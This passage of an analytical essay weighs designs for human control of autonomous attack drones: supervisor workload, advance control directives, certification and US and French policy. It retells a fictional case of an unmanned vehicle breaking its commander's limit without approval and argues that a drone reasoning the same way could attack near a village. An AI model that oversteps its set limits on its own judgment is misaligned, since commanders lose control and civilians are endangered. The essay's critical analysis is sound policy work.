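Van Diggelen and colleagues tried out human-robot teams with eight soldiers, who walked on a treadmill through a virtual search-and-rescue mission alongside unarmed, dog-shaped robots. Some soldiers said that meaningful human control was important but should not mean approving many of the robots' actions. Participants also felt less in control when they could not tell what an out-of-sight robot was doing. A study of eight people working with unarmed robots is weak evidence about combat, but simple arithmetic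 supports the objection to approving many actions.

### The supervisor's workload

If each drone makes ten requests an hour, the supervisor receives 12 × 10 = 120 requests.

- At 20 seconds each, they take 2,400 seconds, or 40 minutes, which is 67% of the hour.
- At 60 seconds each, they take 7,200 seconds, or two hours, which is 200% of the hour.

Even a supervisor who never paused would have only 30 seconds per request, too little for a careful one-minute review. The 20-second review is feasible, but it is as short as the one an Israeli officer described for Lavender's targets.

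Even at a load of 67%, requests wait an average of 20 seconds before the supervisor reaches them if they arrive at random. A vehicle travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 440 metres during the wait and the review.

Intermittent radio makes the delay much worse. If all the drones lose contact for ten minutes and store their requests, 20 will be waiting when the link returns. New requests keep arriving, so the supervisor will need about 20 minutes to clear the backlog, even at 20 seconds per request. By then many of the pictures will be out of date, so the drones should discard old requests and look again.

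An army can reduce the load by changing the mission. In the table below, limiting the drones' targets to tracked armoured vehicles cuts requests from ten to three per drone, and closing the end of the area near the village halves them.

| Design of the mission | Requests per hour | Load at 20 seconds | Load at 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 drones, any military vehicle, whole area | 120 | 67% | 200% |
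| 4 drones, any military vehicle, whole area | 40 | 22% | 67% |
| 12 drones, tracked armour only, whole area | 36 | 20% | 60% |
| 12 drones, any military vehicle, village end closed | 60 | 33% | 100% |
| 12 drones, tracked armour only, village end closed | 18 | 10% | 30% |

Each change makes the team less effective in combat. Using only four drones slows the search, limiting targets to tracked armour lets ammunition lorries through, and a closed zone gives the enemy somewhere to hide. But the narrower target class and the closed zone protect civilians directly, because they reduce the chance that a drone will propose attacking a family's car. Using fewer drones only gives the supervisor more time to notice such a mistake.

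The army could instead assign three supervisors, each of whom would spend 67% of the hour on one-minute reviews. That would preserve the drones' full reach but require more trained people. A very light load is also dangerous, because people are bad at watching for something that rarely happens, as the Patriot crews showed.

### Command before the mission

Hepworth and colleagues object that meaningful human control leads to micromanagement, which wastes the speed of an autonomous machine and may be impossible without a continuous link. They would treat the machine more like a junior officer under "mission command", a practice with Prussian origins in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a mission and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out.

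Devitt (2023) had already used the term "advance control directive" in *Meaningful Human Command*, for a more contractual arrangement. She modelled it on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatments they would accept or refuse if they became unable to decide. A commander would sign the control directive before sending out an autonomous system.

Devitt suggests nine things for the directive to cover. It would describe the machine, the conditions it can handle, the missions it may perform and the laws that apply. It would set out the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for which functions. It would also include safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines, and records for later review.

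The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. A simulation could slow a fast engagement so that people can think through each decision, or speed up a long patrol so that they stay focused. The officer who signs the directive would need to know the system intimately. More senior commanders would need to understand the system's main decision points and would accept ultimate responsibility.

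For the twelve drones, a directive might contain these limits:

- Attack only tracked armoured vehicles, inside the marked area and before 07:00.
- Do not attack within 500 metres of the village, or if anyone on foot is visible within 50 metres of the vehicle.
- Hold fire and return if navigation becomes unreliable.
- Record every attack and report it when radio contact returns.

The supervisor no longer has to approve each attack, so the workload almost disappears and jamming does not stop the mission. But the drones now choose individual vehicles, which makes them autonomous weapons by the Pentagon's definition.

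A directive's main weakness is that it covers only what its writers anticipated. Some armoured ambulances run on tracks and look much like troop carriers. If nobody thought to exclude vehicles with medical markings, a drone might destroy an ambulance without breaking any of the four limits.

Commanders already have a method for finding such gaps. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), who include US Army researchers, describe the "back briefing", in which subordinates explain in detail how they plan to carry out an order. An army could do something similar with the drones by running the directive on a hundred recorded scenes and showing the commander which vehicles they would attack. If those included an ambulance, the commander could correct the directive before anyone died.

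The information behind a directive also goes out of date. Suppose civilians enter the area at random, on average once every five hours. The chance that some have arrived is about 6% twenty minutes after the last check, but 45% after three hours. A short time limit therefore protects civilians even if the drones' software stays the same.

### May the machine break its limits?

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a fictional rescue. A commander orders an unmanned ground vehicle to take a wounded soldier to hospital by a partly hidden route. If a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. A fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle messages the commander but is in a radio dead zone, so it takes the detour without waiting for an answer. The commander later approves, and the soldier reaches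 the hospital.

They present this as a success for mission command, and for an unarmed ambulance it probably is. The 5% limit existed to help save the soldier, and he could have died if the ambulance had waited beside the tree. But if the commander were unable to enforce the 500-metre limit around the village, a drone that reasoned in the same way might decide that destroying a tank justified attacking at 400 metres.

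Devitt's version is safer for weapons because the machine cannot depart from the actions that the directive authorises. A directive could still allow some flexibility if it separated limits that protect people from preferences about how to do the job. The drones might take a longer route or use more fuel on their own initiative, but they could never enlarge the area, extend the deadline or add a type of target.

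Devitt acknowledges that the medical model has a poor record. There is much evidence that advance care directives fail to produce the outcomes that matter to patients, because illness develops in unforeseen ways. She replies that an army can confine a machine to a few functions, which is not possible with a patient. This reply is more convincing for drones over open farmland than for drones in a town.

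More detailed directives will not necessarily help. Devitt mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. A good directive for drones may need to be short and restrictive, so that they do nothing in situations it does not cover.

The medical comparison is more useful on consent. A patient's directive carries little weight if doctors withheld important facts, and Devitt likewise argues that a commander who signs with only partial information cannot be fully responsible. If the manufacturer knew that the drones confused tractors with armoured vehicles and did not say so, the signature should not transfer the blame to the commander.

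### Certification before anyone receives the weapon

A commander in the field cannot measure how often the software makes that mistake. Under certification, an authority outside the unit assesses this months earlier. It approves a specific version of the software for certain targets, terrain and weather, and may also require a particular kind of supervision. The commander decides whether to use the weapon but may not use it outside those conditions.

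Van Diggelen and colleagues call the approved conditions a "moral operational design domain". For example, the naval gun Goalkeeper fires automatically only at fast incoming missiles in open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. They suggest that an army might allow armed ground robots on open battlefields but ban them from towns. A very unpredictable and destructive weapon would be effectively banned, because no conditions would be acceptable.

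Devitt describes how Australia makes certification one part of a longer process. Testers verify the software, measure its reliability and identify its limitations, while lawyers review whether international law permits the weapon. Its future users also undergo training. The government separately approves each deployment, and officials must keep an auditable record of decisions.

A certificate for the twelve drones might cover attacks on tracked armour in open farmland by day. Before issuing it, testers would need to run realistic trials with decoys, tractors and people on foot. The drones would need a lock that stops them from arming outside the approved conditions or after an unapproved software change. Units would have to report mistakes, and someone would need the power to withdraw the certificate.

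The number of trials needed is a serious obstacle. If the drones encounter 300 objects that they should not attack and make no mistakes, testers can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%. At a 1% error rate, drones that encountered 120 such objects in an hour would make 1.2 wrongful attacks on average. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 encounters without a mistake. An army that retrains its software every month to recognise new decoys might have to repeat the trials every month.

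A confidence score from the software cannot fill this gap. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that reports an enemy truck with 95% confidence when the enemy has put out cardboard cut-outs of wheels to fool it. The score is high because it measures how well the image fits what the software learned in training, and the cut-outs fit very well.

A certificate may also make people careless. A supervisor who knows that the drones passed 3,000 trials has a reason to trust their next request, even if it comes from a foggy field unlike anything in the trials.

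### Combining the designs

An army can combine these designs. Certification could establish that the drones recognise tracked armour reliably in open country. A directive could then close the village end and set the deadline, and the supervisor could judge the remaining 18 requests an hour whenever the radio worked. Van Diggelen and colleagues favour this kind of mixture, with people making as many moral decisions as possible in advance, when there is time to think, and keeping real-time control for late changes.

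The designers would still have to decide what a drone does when it finds a tank and cannot reach the supervisor. If it holds fire, a person decides on every target, but the enemy can protect its tanks by jamming. If it attacks, jamming no longer helps the enemy, but nobody looks at the target first. As a compromise, the drone could attack without approval only in a part of the area that people had checked for civilians within the last twenty minutes. This would still be a use of autonomous weapons, though a restricted one.

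### Is a weapon with nobody in the loop ever acceptable?

The philosopher Nathan Wood argues that weapons with no human in or on the loop can be permissible. In a 2023 paper on responsibility gaps, he points out that "autonomous weapon" covers a wide range of systems, and that an objection to some may not apply to others.

The case for allowing some such weapons depends on what people can know before launch. If every vehicle of one type in an area is a lawful target, and civilians are unlikely to arrive in the next 20 minutes, the commander can foresee what the weapon will do and answer for it, so a supervisor watching each attack may have little to add. A supervisor with 20 seconds and a blurred picture might make things worse by rejecting correct identifications or approving wrong ones.

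This argument is convincing about responsibility and accuracy, provided the limits really are narrow. It does not meet Shany and Shereshevsky's demand that someone be free to spare a lawful target. It also does not justify sending the same drones into the village, where the commander could foresee much less.

Jovana Davidovic, another philosopher, wants a clearer distinction between the roles people play around a weapon. In *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (2023), she argues that people who demand human control often fail to say what it is for. She identifies five common purposes, including safety, responsibility and dignity, and argues that different purposes call for different institutions.

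Her point helps sort out the roles in the drone mission. If the supervisor is there for safety, the army should measure whether the supervisor catches mistakes, and use a second piece of software instead if that works better. If the purpose is to have someone responsible, the best person may be the commander who chose the area, since the supervisor has much less power over the outcome. If the purpose is to allow for mercy, someone must see the particular target shortly before the attack. A single overworked supervisor is unlikely to serve all three purposes well.

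### What the official rules require

No treaty specifies which of these designs an army must use. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have not even agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and national rules differ in what they regulate.

The American rules are closest to certification. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, calls for designs that let people apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force, but it does not require a human in the loop. According to CNAS (2023), an American research organisation, this phrase is unchanged from the 2012 version and has been central to the US position at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the Pentagon for missing a chance to clarify it. The phrase allows both a supervisor who judges each target and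 a commander who only sets limits.

The directive's procedures are more specific. Breaking Defense reports that it requires weapons within the policy to pass one review before formal development and another before the armed forces field them. Early laboratory work and field experiments are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defence may waive either review "in cases of urgent military need". The deputy secretary is therefore most likely to waive this safeguard in wartime, when the armed forces are in a hurry to use a new weapon.

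The Pentagon also wants to avoid what it calls an "unintended engagement". The Federation of American Scientists quotes the 2012 definition, which covers damage to people or objects that human operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. The definition is easy to apply if a supervisor picked out one tank and the drone hit another, but harder if the commander approved a whole class of vehicles and the drone attacked an ambulance that fitted the description.

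The directive excludes mines, cyber weapons and systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover software that only proposes targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring the rules closer to addressing the concern about Lavender and Maven.

According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, called for the definitions to be updated rather than completely rewritten. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had asked how the Pentagon would manage the risks if a revision shortened testing or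 made it harder for commanders and operators to use their judgement. A yearly review could help the rules keep up with the technology, but shorter testing would weaken the safeguard the American system relies on most.

France has renounced fully autonomous lethal weapons but not partly autonomous ones, a distinction its Defence Ethics Committee explained in 2021. A fully autonomous weapon could change its own rules of operation and act outside the chain of command. A partly autonomous weapon may identify and attack targets by itself for a limited time, within a framework that commanders have set and that it cannot alter.

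Under a directive like Devitt's, the twelve drones would probably count as partly autonomous, although the Pentagon would call them autonomous. If they could relax their own limits, as the rescue vehicle did, they would be closer to what France has renounced. The distinction also explains how France can reject fully autonomous weapons and still plan a robotic unit for missions with "complete autonomy". France rules out machines that escape command, but not machines that select their own targets.

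The Geneva conference of November 2026 did not produce a common standard. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the talks will continue until 2028. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiating binding rules, and Løvold, who works for an advocacy group, says a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol. But the conference decides by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. A draft from the final night mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions", but those words were gone by 3:30 in the morning.

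The language of the talks had already moved away from meaningful human control. Hepworth and colleagues note that the expert group on these weapons now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This wording could cover all three designs, which makes it easier for governments to accept but less useful to an army deciding what to build.

According to Voice of America, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had reached their own agreement that month that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Even if both governments honour it, "involved" could describe a supervisor who studies each target for a minute or an official who approved the software a year earlier.

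### Which design feature answers which objection

The designs address objections about error, time and responsibility much better than objections to killing by machine itself, or to the policy the machine is used to carry out.

| Objection | Design feature that helps | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The machine mistakes civilians for targets | Realistic trials, narrow target classes and closed areas | Errors too rare for the trials to reveal |
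| The machine does not recognise surrender or injury | A person who sees the target before the attack, and a ban on targeting people directly | People inside or near a vehicle when the link is down |
| The enemy jams the link | Limits stored on the drone, and a rule to hold fire when contact or navigation fails | Less military effect under heavy jamming |
| The enemy deceives the sensors | Frequent retraining, with new tests each time | Better decoys |
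| The supervisor cannot intervene in time | Fewer requests per supervisor, and approvals that expire | Attacks too fast for any human decision |
| Approval becomes a routine click | A cap on workload, and planted wrong targets to test whether supervisors notice them | Superiors who demand more targets |
| Nobody answers for a wrongful attack | A signed directive, named responsibilities and full records | Accidents that nobody could have foreseen |
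| The process reduces people to data | None, if the process itself is wrong; a ban on targeting people directly limits its use | People inside the vehicles that the weapon may attack |
| Nobody can spare a lawful target | A person who decides shortly before each attack, with time and a clear view | No such chance when only a directive or certificate governs the attack |
| Soldiers kill without risking their lives | None | The whole objection, for those who accept it |
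| Soldiers lose moral skill through lack of practice | Regular decisions for people to make, and reviews of recorded attacks | Uncertainty about how much practice they need |
| The machine directs the soldiers | A protected right to refuse, and time to check | Pressure to obey when speed saves lives |
| Leaders choose unlawful or reckless targets | None that leaders cannot override | Political and legal restraint of the leaders themselves |
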